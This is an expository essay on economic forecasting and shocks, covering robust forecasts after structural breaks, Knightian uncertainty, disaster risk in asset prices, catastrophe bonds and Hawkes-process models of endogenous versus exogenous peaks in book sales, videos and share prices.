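"Same as last period" is the simplest robust forecast, meaning one that recovers quickly after a location shift. It uses no estimate of the average, so it cannot return to an outdated one. However, it treats every chance disturbance as if it were permanent. If the disturbances in the example have a standard deviation of 1, the old equation's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 1.00 before the drop and 1.80 afterwards. For "same as last period", it is 1.15 before the drop and again once the variable has settled. Its errors are therefore slightly larger in quiet times, but it avoids a long run of large errors after a shift.

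Hendry was teaching a course on forecasting at the Bank of Japan in March 2009 when news arrived that Japanese exports were 40% down on a year earlier. Someone asked what his methods would forecast for the next month, and he answered another 40% fall. His audience expected a recovery, but exports were 70% down before they recovered. Hendry and Mizon later compared a conventional equation for annual export growth with a robust version, using data from July 2008 to June 2011. The robust version took the latest growth rate and added 95% of the latest change in that rate. Its typical error was 0.098, compared with 0.124 for the conventional equation (both in logarithms), but it overshot at turning points. The standard errors they report, 0.076 for the robust equation and 0.039 for the conventional one, suggest that the robust version was appreciably less accurate in ordinary times.

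Castle and Hendry report in the Economics Observatory article that a smoother robust method would have cut the typical error in forecasts of British productivity by two-thirds, from 3.63 to 1.21. Both comparisons cover periods in which the authors already knew that a large shift had occurred, and robust methods should do best in such periods.

Sometimes a forecaster gets this protection by accident. Castle and colleagues fitted a simple equation to monthly British GDP in 2019 and 2020, a period that included the largest fall ever recorded. The equation described those two years very poorly but forecast the next eighteen months well. When they added terms for the breaks, it described the past closely but forecast badly. They say the first version forecast well because leaving breaks out of an equation pushes the estimate of ρ towards 1, and an equation with ρ equal to 1 forecasts much like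 "same as last period".

No robust method avoids the first error after a shift. In the table, both forecasts miss by 1.5 in the first period, and neither gives any warning of the next drop. Castle and Hendry accept that little can be done before a large unexpected shift, such as the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, but they argue that forecasters should avoid repeating the same mistake once the shift is visible.

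Even then, a shift is difficult to recognise from one observation. Suppose the variable has been at 2 and comes in at 0.5. The best forecast for the next period is 1.25 if this was a chance disturbance, but −0.25 if the average has dropped to −1, and the data so far are the same in both cases. Someone who treats every surprise as a chance disturbance will be slow to notice a real shift, while treating every surprise as a shift will lead to frequent false alarms.

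### Risk and uncertainty

The distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who called the first "risk" and the second "uncertainty" in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). A business that knew the odds of every loss could treat losses as a regular cost, as an insurer does, and would have no reason to expect a profit for bearing them. Knight thought real profits and losses come from changes that nobody can foresee.

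Frydman, Johansen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Asset Prices Under Knightian Uncertainty* that many modern models called Knightian leave these changes out. Typically, investors in such a model do not know which of several processes generates the data, but the processes never change, so with enough data the investors could learn which one is right. Models that switch between a boom and a bust with fixed probabilities have a similar limitation. *Fixed Models in a Changing World* points out that nothing unforeseen can happen in them, because the list of possible states is complete from the start.

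Frydman and colleagues instead let a parameter that governs company earnings, and through them dividends, change at times and by amounts that have no probabilities. The only restriction is that it stays within a fixed interval. Suppose the interval corresponds to average dividends of between $8 and $12 a share. Even with an infinitely long record, investors could not work out where in this range a future value will lie. They might consider only part of it, say $9 to $11, and if they dislike this kind of uncertainty, they will value the share as if the average were going to be $9. Investors can therefore still forecast a range. But the limits of the range are themselves a forecast of how large a change can be, and Frydman and colleagues assume that these limits are right.

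Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, object that a person can always give a probability. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti equated a person's probabilities with the rates at which they would bet. If an analyst would pay up to 3 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a certain strait closes this year, then in practice she gives the closure a 3% chance, even if she calls it unknowable. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) sets out a more general theorem by Leonard Savage. If a person's choices between gambles satisfy certain plausible axioms, exactly one set of probabilities, together with a measure of how much the person values each outcome, accounts for all those choices.

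People do not always choose this way. Many would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins the prize. To justify this preference with probabilities, they would have to believe that red and black each have less than a 50% chance of being drawn from the unknown urn, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to 100%. Daniel Ellsberg described this pattern in 1961, and *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) treats it as evidence that Knight's uncertainty is real. A Bayesian can answer that people who choose this way are making a common mistake.

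Hendry has argued that in a world with breaks, nobody can form a prior (the probability distribution a Bayesian starts with before seeing the data) without a crystal ball. Andrew Gelman replied in *Philosophy of Bayesian statistics* (2012) that Hendry was singling out priors and leaving other statistical assumptions unchallenged. This seems fair, because forecasting "same as last period" also requires an assumption about how the future resembles the past. In the comments on Gelman's post, one reader argued that for any prior there is some break that would make its forecasts completely wrong. Another answered that newer Bayesian methods don't require fixing the number of breaks in advance.

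A more convincing reply to the Bayesian objection is that a probability may contain no information. Savage's axioms require a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another, but not to have any predictive skill. Nobody can give an event a probability until someone has described it, either. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts Knight's uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but not their odds, with what John Kay and Mervyn King call "radical uncertainty", where people cannot even conceive of some of the events. In 1850, nobody could have offered odds on a computer virus shutting down hospitals. A careful forecaster might have set aside 5% for "something I haven't thought of". That would have been consistent, but it would not have helped any hospital prepare for a virus.

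A probability for something new can still be informative under the right conditions. Suppose naturalists catch 100 animals, five of which are the only ones of their species in the catch. A standard estimate of the chance that the next animal will belong to a species they haven't yet caught is 5 in 100. They can make this estimate without knowing anything else about the new species. The estimate works because they sample from the same population throughout. Hendry and Mizon doubt that economists could ever write down a similar distribution covering all future breaks.

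Most events that economists call exogenous shocks are not new in this sense. Wars, embargoes, epidemics and earthquakes have happened many times, so people can at least describe them and ask how reliable the available odds are. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* treats the difference between risk and deep uncertainty as a matter of degree, which depends on how wide a range of probabilities a person has to consider. A seismologist might be able to narrow the yearly chance of a large earthquake on a well-studied fault to between 1% and 3%, while a diplomat might be unable to narrow the chance of a war between two particular countries further than between 1% and 20%.

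## The argument that unforeseeable events cannot be priced in

Sornette considers the earthquake in Kobe, Japan, on 17 January 1995 an irrefutable case of a shock from outside, because traders had no way to foresee it. The same reasoning seems to lie behind the CFA Institute's statement about exogenous shocks, and it has four steps:

1. Market prices reflect only what the people in the market know.
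2. None of those people could foresee the event.
3. So the price did not reflect the event's effect beforehand.
4. So nobody could have used the price to forecast the event.

The argument works for a particular earthquake but not for the class of events it belongs to. Nobody could foresee that an earthquake would strike Kobe on that Tuesday morning, but everyone in Tokyo knew that a severe earthquake could strike somewhere in Japan, because one had destroyed much of their city in 1923.

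### Where the first premise comes from

Paul Samuelson's *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted 2015) showed mathematically that, under fairly general assumptions, the next change in a price is uncorrelated with earlier changes. If a price already equals the average of what traders expect, only new information will move it.

Suppose an asset will pay $100 at the end of the year, or $60 if a disaster comes first, and traders put the chance of a disaster at 2%. If they care only about the average payoff and we ignore interest, the price is $99.20. A report due tomorrow has a one-in-ten chance of raising the probability of disaster to 11%, which would lower the price to $95.60, and a nine-in-ten chance of reducing that probability to 1%, which would raise the price to $99.60. Weighted by their chances, tomorrow's two possible prices average $99.20, the same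 as today's price. The traders know that the price will move and what it might move to, but on average they can't make money by guessing the direction.

Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, turned this into a general definition. A market is efficient if its prices "fully reflect" all available information. With Φ(*t*) for the information set at time *t*, *p* for the price and *r* for the return,

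E[*p*(*t* + 1) | Φ(*t*)] = (1 + E[*r*(*t* + 1) | Φ(*t*)]) × *p*(*t*)

The expected return here is the return investors require for holding an asset that risky. Once they have set it using everything in Φ(*t*), no trading rule that uses only Φ(*t*) can beat it on average.

The strength of the claim depends on what information Φ contains. Fama distinguished a weak form, in which Φ contains only past prices, a semi-strong form, in which it contains everything obviously public, and a strong form, which adds what only a few people know. The date of the Kobe earthquake was in none of these sets before it struck, and the plan to invade Kuwait in 1990 was only in the strong-form set. News of a new virus in Wuhan was public from the beginning of 2020, so markets could respond to it.

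Few economists believe the strictest version of the efficient market hypothesis. Fama (1991) calls it "surely false" because gathering information and trading on it cost money. A more sensible version is that prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost more than it earned. This gives traders little incentive to research rare disasters. A trader who correctly estimates the annual chance of a disaster at 3%, when everyone else thinks it is 1%, will wait 33 years on average for one to happen.

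Goldberg and Frydman raise the more basic objection that an asset's value unfolds in ways nobody can fully foresee, so there is no true value for competing investors to discover. This is a serious objection to the claim that prices are right, but the argument about shocks requires only that prices contain no information beyond what traders know.

Even so, a price can reflect more information than any single trader has. Suppose a ship insurer, a hotel owner and an oil broker each notice a different odd thing about a country, and each sign alone triples the odds of a war there. If the chance was initially 1%, each of them now thinks it is about 3%. Somebody who had seen all three signs, and knew that they were independent, would put it at about 21%. If all three sell, the price could fall further than any one of them would have thought reasonable. Premise 2 therefore has to be that the traders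 could not have foreseen the event even by pooling what they knew. This is harder to establish than that each of them was surprised.

### The price of a possible disaster

Most investors would pay less than $99.20 for the asset in the example, because they want a risk premium. Its size depends on how much more an extra dollar is worth to people who have just lost two-fifths of their income. Economists call the value of one extra dollar its marginal utility, and they often assume that it is proportional to consumption to the power −γ, where γ measures how strongly people dislike risk. If γ is 3 and consumption falls to 0.6 of its normal level in the disaster, an extra dollar is then worth 0.6^−3, or about 4.63 times as much as usual. Investors who weight the two outcomes accordingly will pay

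(0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 4.63 × 60) / (0.98 + 0.02 × 4.63) ≈ $96.55

The discount from $100 is $3.45, of which 80 cents is the expected loss and $2.65 is compensation for risk. If nobody has imagined such a disaster, investors will give it no weight and pay $100.

When the disaster happens, the price falls by $40 if nobody had imagined it and by $36.55 if everybody had judged its probability correctly. These falls are so similar that a crash is not evidence that traders had ignored the risk.

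The table gives the price for other chances and other attitudes to risk.

| Chance of disaster | Investors care only about averages | γ = 3 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| 1% | $99.60 | $98.21 | $97.11 |
| 2% | $99.20 | $96.55 | $94.56 |
| 4% | $98.40 | $93.53 | $90.27 |

The risk premium again makes it hard to infer the chance of a disaster from a price. A price of $96.55 is consistent with a chance of 2% if γ is 3, about 1.2% if γ is 4, and 8.6% if investors care only about averages. Fama calls a general version of this difficulty the joint-hypothesis problem. Any test of whether prices reflect information properly must also assume a theory of what investors require for bearing risk, so a strange price may mean that either the market or the theory is wrong.

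The zero in the first row may also be too simple, because investors can allow for a disaster without describing it. An option that pays out if share prices fall by a fifth does so whatever the cause. At the time of the Kobe earthquake, Nick Leeson, a trader at the British bank Barings, had sold large numbers of options that would lose him money if Japanese shares moved sharply in either direction. The Nikkei index of Japanese shares barely moved on the day of the earthquake, then fell 5.6% the following Monday. Leeson increased his bets on a recovery, and by the end of February he had lost more than £800 million and ruined the bank. The people who bought his options had paid for protection against any large move, so they were covered against an earthquake even if they had never thought of one.

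### How much disaster risk do share prices contain?

Rare disasters may explain why shares have returned so much more than safe assets. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott pointed out in 1985 that American shares had returned an average of 6.98% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978, while safe short-term debt had returned 0.80%. A standard model with the usual mild swings in consumption could account for a gap of at most 0.35 percentage points, compared with the actual 6.18.

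Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, added a small chance of a crash to their model. Investors in this version demand a high return because a crash might ruin them, and in a period without one they receive compensation for something that never happened. Rietz searched for combinations of crash size, probability and risk aversion that would reproduce the historical returns. Some of them were:

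| Crash | Chance per year | Risk aversion needed (γ) | Extra return on shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output falls by a quarter | 1.4% | 8.85 | 6.49 points |
| Output halves | 0.3% | 5.30 | 6.15 points |
| Output halves | 0.1% | 6.70 | 6.14 points |
| Nearly all output disappears | 0.01% | 1.59 | 6.17 points |

Rietz describes the crash in the last row as "unprecedented, but conceivable". No country's statistics contain such a crash, yet a one-in-ten-thousand chance of one would explain the whole gap with only mild risk aversion. An event that has never happened can therefore affect prices, provided investors can conceive of it.

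Mehra and Prescott rejected this solution in a reply, *The equity risk premium* (1988), and many other economists were sceptical too. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, attributes the scepticism mainly to a belief that real disasters were neither frequent nor large enough. He therefore counted the disasters in 35 countries over the twentieth century, defining a disaster as a cumulative fall of at least 15% in a country's output per person over consecutive years. He found 60, a frequency of 1.7% per country per year. The falls ranged from 15% to 64% and averaged 29%.

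In Barro's model, the extra return on shares is

γσ² + *p*(1 − *q*) × E[*b* × ((1 − *b*)^−γ − 1)]

after a little rearrangement. Here σ is the ordinary variation in growth, *p* is the yearly chance of a disaster, *b* is the fraction of output lost, and *q* is the chance that the government partly defaults on its debt in a disaster, usually through inflation. The last part multiplies the size of a loss by how much more an extra dollar is worth during it. With γ equal to 4, the formula gives 3.6 percentage points, or 5.4 after an adjustment for companies' debts. The historical figure for seven large economies is about 7, and the model without disasters gives 0.16.

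This is a large improvement, but it depends heavily on γ and on a few severe disasters. Lowering γ from 4 to 3 reduces the adjusted figure from 5.4 points to 2.4. With γ at 4, a 64% fall, like those in Germany and Greece around the Second World War, contributes 44 times as much to the formula as a 29% fall. If all 60 disasters had been of average size, the figure before the debt adjustment would have been about 1 point instead of 3.6.

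The 60 disasters are also not separate pieces of evidence, since Barro assigns 47 of them to the two world wars or the Great Depression. Counting these as three global events in a century gives a yearly chance of 3%, but with so few events the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 9%. In *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, Barro and Ursua (2011) extended the data to 28 countries for consumption and 40 for output, and again found that disasters could account for the average return on shares, assuming reasonable risk aversion.

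The investors in Barro's model also know *p* exactly, although nobody in 1900 could have learned it from the record of the twentieth century. The calculation shows that investors who knew these odds would have priced shares roughly as real investors did, which makes it plausible that real prices include a good deal of disaster risk. It can't show that real investors had anything like the right odds in mind. Barro's disasters are also much larger than most of the events that people call shocks. Using Sornette's figure of $200 billion, the Kobe earthquake cost about 4% of Japan's annual output, far too little to count as one of Barro's disasters.

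### The peso problem

From 1954, the Mexican government held the peso at 8 American cents. Investors still demanded more interest on pesos than on dollars, and for two decades this looked like a mistake, because the devaluation they seemed to fear did not come. In 1976 the government gave up the fixed rate, and the peso soon fell to about 5 cents.

If lenders had believed there was an 8% chance each year of a fall of that size, they would have wanted about 3 percentage points of extra interest to compensate. Even if they were right, there was a 19% chance of twenty years without a devaluation. An economist who studied such a period would have found that lenders were wrong in the same direction every year, and might have concluded that they were irrational.

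Economists call this a peso problem. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) explains that prices can make a market look flawed when they include a possible outcome very different from present conditions. The argument that unforeseeable events cannot be in prices leaves out this possibility. Here the price included a forecast of the event for years before it happened, though nothing in the record during that time suggested the forecast was any good.

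Barro finds that a peso problem explains less of the high return on shares than one would expect. The problem could arise here too because economists tend to have the best data for countries that escaped disaster, where high returns might simply be luck. In his model, the extra return on shares, after adjusting for debt, is 5.4 percentage points over all periods and 5.9 over periods without disasters. Luck therefore accounts for only half a point, and almost all the rest is compensation that investors would demand even if their records included the usual number of disasters.

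### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers and governments have created a market that explicitly prices the risk of certain kinds of disaster. A catastrophe bond works like insurance, with investors as the insurers. They put up money, which a separate company keeps in safe assets, and receive interest well above the ordinary rate. If a disaster meets the contract's conditions, such as an earthquake above a certain strength in a certain area within three years, they lose some or all of their money to the insurer or government that arranged the bond. Otherwise they get it back.

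In 2008 investors bought $300 million of Muteki bonds, which covered earthquakes in Japan. They lost the whole amount after the Tohoku earthquake of March 2011. Nobody had predicted that earthquake or the one at Kobe. But the investors had agreed a price for the risk of such an earthquake three years earlier, after specialists had estimated how likely it was.

The World Bank arranged something similar for epidemics in 2017. The riskier of its two pandemic bonds, worth $95 million, paid 11.1 percentage points more than a benchmark interest rate. Its holders stood to lose everything if an outbreak of one of several kinds of virus, including coronaviruses, spread far enough and killed enough people. Investors were therefore charging for the risk of a disease like COVID-19 more than two years before anyone had heard of it. The COVID-19 outbreak met the conditions in the spring of 2020, and the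 Bank paid out about $196 million to poor countries.

Investors usually want considerably more than the expected loss on a catastrophe bond, so the 11.1 points do not mean they thought there was an 11% chance of a loss each year. Disaster models like Barro's do not explain this well, because a local earthquake barely changes the consumption of investors around the world, and a bond covering one should therefore carry almost no premium. Part of the difference probably comes from doubts about the specialists' estimates and from the small number of investors willing to study such contracts. These prices may therefore be a poor measure of a disaster's probability, but investors can clearly put a price on a shock from outside.

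### When a few traders know

Premise 2 fails if someone in the market knew about the event beforehand. This is very unlikely for an earthquake, but somebody always knows about a war, a coup or a terrorist attack, because somebody has to plan it. Sornette suggests that insiders may have seen signs of the August 1991 coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, as well as of the invasion of Kuwait.

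It is hard to prove that such people have traded on what they knew. In the days before the attacks of 11 September 2001, traders bought unusual numbers of options that would gain value if shares in two American airlines fell. The official American inquiry found that a single investment institution with no conceivable link to the attackers had bought 95% of one airline's options on the busiest day, as part of a strategy that also involved buying shares in the other. The law professors Robert Jackson and Joshua Mitts reported a sharp rise in bets against a fund of Israeli shares five days before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Tel Aviv Stock Exchange disputed their reading and pointed out that they had overstated the possible profit on one bank's shares a hundredfold by reading prices in agorot as shekels.

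Anyone who searches trading records after an attack will probably find something odd. If an investigator examines the shares of 200 companies and counts trading as unusual when it is in the top 5% of days for that company, ten companies will qualify on average on an ordinary day.

Prediction markets provide clearer cases, because their contracts can refer directly to military operations. In February 2026, Israeli prosecutors charged an army reservist and a civilian with using secret information to bet on military operations on the exchange Polymarket. Shortly before American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, a new Polymarket account bet about $32,000 that he would lose power by the end of the month, and won more than $400,000.

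These winnings also show how little the price had moved. To win that much from its stake, the account must have paid an average of only about 7 cents for each contract that paid $1. If its owner knew about the raid, premise 2 was false, yet the price still implied a chance of only about 7%. An insider has good reason to buy quietly, and other traders cannot tell whether a buyer is an insider or a gambler. Fama concluded in 1991, from studies of company insiders, that they have information that prices do not fully reflect. So even when a few traders can foresee an event, step 3 of the argument may be nearly true, because the price reflects only a little of what they know, usually too little for an outsider to distinguish from noise.

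### When everyone has the news

The early months of COVID-19 raise the opposite problem, because the information was public. China confirmed on 20 January 2020 that the virus passed between people, and closed off Wuhan on 23 January. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. Yet the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 1.8% between the closing of Wuhan and 19 February, when it reached a record high. Italy closed off several towns the following weekend, and share prices began to fall on Monday 24 February. By 23 March the index was 34% below its February high.

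Some markets had responded much earlier. China is the largest importer of oil, and the oil price fell by nearly a fifth between 20 January and 10 February. Stefano Ramelli and Alexander Wagner found that American companies more exposed to trade with China did worse than others from late January. Traders had noticed the virus, but most seem to have thought of it as a problem for China and its suppliers.

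A defender of the market can reply that a pandemic was still unlikely. If traders in mid-February expected a pandemic to cut share prices by a third, a 5% chance of one would have justified a discount of less than 2%. The S&P 500 often moves that much in a week for no obvious reason, so it could have reached a record high even if traders had sensibly allowed for the risk. Traders also had grounds for optimism. Outside China there were fewer than 1,000 confirmed cases, and the outbreak of SARS, a related virus, had ended in 2003 after killing fewer than 800 people. None of the five international emergencies the WHO had previously declared had caused a crash.

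Option prices offer a stricter test. The VIX, an index calculated from them, measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move over the next 30 days. On 19 February it stood at about 14, which corresponds to a typical move of about 4% over the month and is below the index's long-run average of about 19. Thirty days later, the S&P 500 had fallen 32%. If investors had thought there was a 5% chance of such a fall within the month, this alone would have put the VIX at around 25. A reading of 14 implies that they put the chance at less than 2%, even if they expected no other movement.

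So the market put a very low probability on a crash in the following month. This could still be defended, because traders might have expected a pandemic to develop more slowly, and 2% could have been a fair estimate even though the crash happened. But the precedents were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each international emergency had a 30% chance of causing a crash, there would still be a 17% chance that five would pass without one. Given what the Chinese government was already doing to contain the virus, option prices that implied a quieter month than usual are difficult to justify.

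If traders did underestimate the risk, premise 1 was still true, because prices contained only what people knew. But traders had failed to draw the right conclusion from what they knew, so it would have been wrong to infer from the price that the pandemic had been unforeseeable.

### How much a calm price reveals

The argument shows that a price can't reflect the date of an event that nobody can date, and that most of the event's effect will come as a surprise when it happens. But a price can still reflect the odds of a class of events, as the price of a catastrophe bond does. A forecaster may still want to know whether it is reassuring when prices don't react.

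In some cases, calm prices are no evidence that a shock isn't coming. Japanese shares would have been just as calm on the eve of the Kobe earthquake whether or not the fault was about to slip. For threats that traders might notice, calm prices are some evidence against the threat. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a serious threat is developing. She expects prices to be calm 95% of the time if there is no threat, and 50% of the time if there is one, because traders may miss it or misjudge it. If prices are calm, she should lower her estimate to about 5.5%, which is a useful change but does not rule out the threat.

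High share prices are even less reassuring. In the example at the start, a greater chance of disaster always lowered the price because the return on a safe asset was fixed at zero. In Barro's model, a greater chance of disaster also makes people want to save more, which raises the price of all assets. With γ at 4, shares cost 9.7 times yearly earnings if there is no chance of a disaster, 19.6 times if the chance is 1.7% a year, and 37 times if it is 2.5%. The greater danger appears instead in the return on safe government debt, which drops from 12.7% to 3.5% and then to −0.7%. These results apply to disasters that threaten the whole world. If investors can move their money elsewhere, a greater risk to one country lowers the price of that country's shares.

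## How shocks from within build up and die away

The belief that crises from within have warning signs rests largely on a theory of activity in which events trigger further events. Seismologists use the theory to describe aftershocks, and Sornette and his collaborators have applied it to book sales, online videos and share prices. It predicts that a shock from outside comes abruptly and fades fairly quickly, while a shock from within builds up gradually and fades more slowly.

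### Events that trigger other events

In 1971 the statistician Alan Hawkes described a process in which every event makes further events more likely for a while. Sales of a book are a convenient example. Some people buy it because they read a review or happen to see it in a shop. Some of those buyers recommend it to friends, a few of the friends buy it days or months later, and they recommend it in turn. The expected rate of sales at time *t* is then

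λ(*t*) = μ + Σ φ(*t* − *t*ᵢ)

Here μ is the rate of sales caused directly from outside, and the sum runs over all earlier sales, at times *t*ᵢ. The function φ is the amount one sale still adds to the rate after a given delay. The area under φ is the branching ratio, *n*, the average number of further sales that one sale directly triggers.

Suppose *n* is 0.8 and a review sells 100 copies. Those buyers persuade 80 more people, who persuade 64, who persuade about 51, and so on, until the review has led to 500 sales. In general, each outside event leads to 1/(1 − *n*) events, counting itself, and a fraction *n* of all events come from other events, so 80% of the sales here are endogenous. Small differences in *n* matter a lot near 1, since one outside event leads to 10 events if *n* is 0.9 but 100 if *n* is 0.99. If *n* is above 1, the cascade can keep growing until it runs out of people to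 reach.

### Why the two kinds of peak differ

Delays vary enormously in this theory, so one friend may buy the book the same day and another may take a year. The theory takes φ(*t*) to be proportional to 1/*t*^(1+θ), where θ is between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.3, the share of friends who have yet to act only halves each time the wait grows tenfold.

Suppose a television programme praises the book, which is a single push from outside. If *n* is close to 1, each generation of buyers is about as large as the one before, so total sales are roughly proportional to the number of generations that have had time to buy. Long delays are common, so this number grows slowly, in proportion to *t*^θ. The rate of sales is the slope of that curve, so it falls as 1/*t*^(1−θ). Sales do not build up before the programme, because buyers have nothing to react to until it airs.

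If *n* is well below 1, the cascade dies out after a few generations. Most late sales then come from people who saw the programme and took a long time to act, so the rate falls as 1/*t*^(1+θ), like φ itself. For values in between, the decline starts at the slower rate and switches to the faster one after a time of roughly

*t*\* ≈ 1/(1 − *n*)^(1/θ)

in units of the shortest delay. With θ at 0.3, this is about 10 units if *n* is 0.5 and 2,200 if *n* is 0.9.

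A peak can also occur without any large push, if many small ones happen to add up. Sornette and Helmstetter worked out the average course of activity around such a peak. Write *K*(*t*) for the response function, the average effect of a push after a time *t*, which for *n* near 1 is proportional to 1/*t*^(1−θ). A push that came a time *u* before the peak adds *K*(*u*) to activity at the peak and *K*(*u* + *t*) to activity at a time *t* after it. Activity at the two moments is correlated because the same pushes affect both. Adding up over all pushes, the average activity above the normal level is proportional to

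∫ *K*(*u*) *K*(*u* + *t*) d*u* ∝ 1/*t*^(1−2θ)

if θ is below 0.5. The correlation depends only on how far apart the two moments are, so the average rise before the peak is a mirror image of the fall after it.

Activity fades more slowly after an inside peak than after an outside push because some of the pushes behind an inside peak came long before it. The response to each push loses a fixed proportion of its strength each time its age doubles, so old responses weaken more slowly than new ones. With θ at 0.3, activity on the tenth day is about 20% of its first-day level after an outside push and about 40% after an inside peak.

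This difference in speed depends on long delays. The influence of each event would die away exponentially if a friend who had not yet bought the book were equally likely to buy it on any given day. In that case, Sornette and Helmstetter's formulas give the same speed of decline for both kinds of shock, and only the build-up would distinguish them.

### Book sales and online videos

Sornette recounts a small test with a known outside cause. On 14 April 1999 the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* published an interview with him and Anders Johansen about stock market crashes, with the web addresses of their papers. Downloads jumped from less than one to several tens a day, then declined as 1/*t*^0.58, which implies that θ is about 0.4. After a similar interview with Johansen, the exponent was close to 1. Sornette suspects that *n* was lower that time, which put the decline between the slow rate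 and the fast one. He may be right, but with θ at 0.4 this explanation could fit any exponent from 0.6 to 1.4, so one decline is a weak test of the theory.

In *Endogenous Versus Exogenous Shocks in Complex Networks*, Sornette, Deschâtres and colleagues (2004) ran a larger test with data from a website that recorded the Amazon sales ranks of some 14,000 books every six hours. Amazon kept its sales figures confidential, so they used a formula to estimate sales from ranks. Among books that had reached the top 50, they found about 1,000 peaks, each at least 2.5 times the book's average over three months. *Strong Women Stay Young*, a health book by Miriam Nelson, jumped from a rank in the 2,000s to sixth in less than twelve hours in June 2002, just after the *New York Times* recommended it. Sales of Nora Roberts's novel *Heaven and Earth* rose and fell over about four months that year without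 any such article.

Many of the peaks had complicated aftermaths, so the researchers kept only the 138 where a power law closely fitted the decline. The exponents formed two clusters, with medians of about 0.75 and 0.45. The theory predicts 0.7 and 0.4 when θ is 0.3. The researchers then looked at sales before the peaks, which they had not used to measure the exponents. In the strictest version of this check, they compared peaks where sales had risen at least thirtyfold in four days with peaks where sales had less than doubled, which left only 30 peaks. Sales fell faster after the abrupt peaks, and around the gradual peaks the rise roughly mirrored the fall.

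This is good evidence that abrupt peaks fade faster, at least among the seventh of the sample that behaved simply enough to analyse. The exact exponents are less certain because they depend on converting ranks to sales, which assumes that sales are proportional to rank to the power −1/2. If the true power were −2/3, exponents of 0.7 and 0.4 would become 0.93 and 0.53, and no single θ would fit both. Deschâtres and Sornette (2005) also noticed in *The Dynamics of Book Sales* that Amazon switched between at least two ranking schemes, and that for some books the expected decline appeared only after 10 to 20 days.

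Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, followed the actual view counts of nearly 5 million YouTube videos for eight months. About 90% had little activity or looked like random viewing, which left about 500,000 with bursts. They sorted these by the share of a video's views that came on its busiest day. The most common exponents were about 1.4 for videos with at least 80% of their views on that day, 0.6 for videos with between 20% and 80%, and 0.2 for the rest. These match 1 + θ, 1 − θ and 1 − 2θ with θ at 0.4, so the first two classes would be responses to outside pushes, with low and high *n* respectively, and the third would be peaks from within.

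The match is partly a result of how the videos were sorted. A video whose views fall quickly will naturally have a large share of them on its busiest day, so sorting by this share partly sorts by speed of decline. Crane and Sornette found stronger evidence when they grouped videos by their exponents alone, as the videos with the slowest declines had also grown the most beforehand.

Mitchell and Cates (2009), in *Hawkes process as a model of social interactions*, simulated the process to see how much individual bursts should vary. They ran 700 bursts for each setting, most of them with an initial shock of 5,000 views, and considered only outside shocks. The share of views at the peak separated high *n* from low *n* without error. But the simulated exponents varied much less than those in the YouTube data, some of which would require a θ outside the range the model allows. The theory seems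 to describe the average video in each class better than it describes individual videos.

A gradual build-up can also have an outside cause. Crane and Sornette illustrate the two shapes with internet searches. Searches for "tsunami" jumped after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004, while searches for "Harry Potter movie" grew well before a film's release and fell almost symmetrically afterwards. They attribute the second pattern to word of mouth. But the release date was public and the studio had reason to advertise it, so much of the growth may have come from people anticipating an outside event. In that case, the build-up would suggest that people could foresee the event, whether its cause was inside or outside.

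### Volatility after a shock

In financial markets, researchers usually apply the theory to volatility, the typical size of price movements in either direction. Sornette, Malevergne and Muzy, in *Volatility Fingerprints of Large Shocks*, compared how volatility declined after three events. After the Soviet coup of August 1991 and the attacks of 11 September 2001, the extra volatility declined roughly as 1/*t*^0.5. After the crash of October 1987, it declined roughly as 1/*t*^0.3, an estimate they took from other researchers. At these rates, the extra volatility on the hundredth day would be a tenth of its first-day level after the coup or the attacks, and a quarter after the crash.

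They interpret the 1987 crash as the combined effect of many small pieces of bad news, none of which could have caused it alone. Slow fading is consistent with this account, but one crash is not enough evidence to distinguish the account from others, such as Danielsson's account of forced selling by portfolio insurers. The prediction also comes from a different model, in which the logarithm of volatility has long memory and the speed of decline after an inside shock depends on the shock's size.

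Data on individual shares provide many more cases. *Stock price jumps* (Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues, 2008) compared the prices of American shares, minute by minute, with news from the Dow Jones wire. It defined a jump as a one-minute price movement more than four times the average movement over the previous two hours. The extra volatility after a jump declined roughly as 1/*t* if the jump came with news, and more slowly, roughly as 1/*t*^0.5, if it did not.

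Joulin and colleagues suspect that most of the jumps without news come from a temporary shortage of offers to buy or sell. The offers waiting on an exchange at any moment amount to perhaps a hundred-thousandth of a company's value. Traders withdraw these offers at the first sign of trouble, and an ordinary order can then move the price a long way. Joulin and colleagues also found that unusually large trades did not cause the largest jumps, which fits this explanation.

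In *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021) did a similar study of 300 shares on the New York Stock Exchange from 2015 to 2019. They identified jumps in each share's price, after allowing for its recent volatility and the time of day, and grouped jumps that came close together into clusters. To exclude the effects of general economic news, they removed clusters that overlapped with jumps in more than 30 other shares. They also removed clusters within 100 minutes of another in the same share. This left 106,680 clusters, of which only 1,073 began close to a news story about the company.

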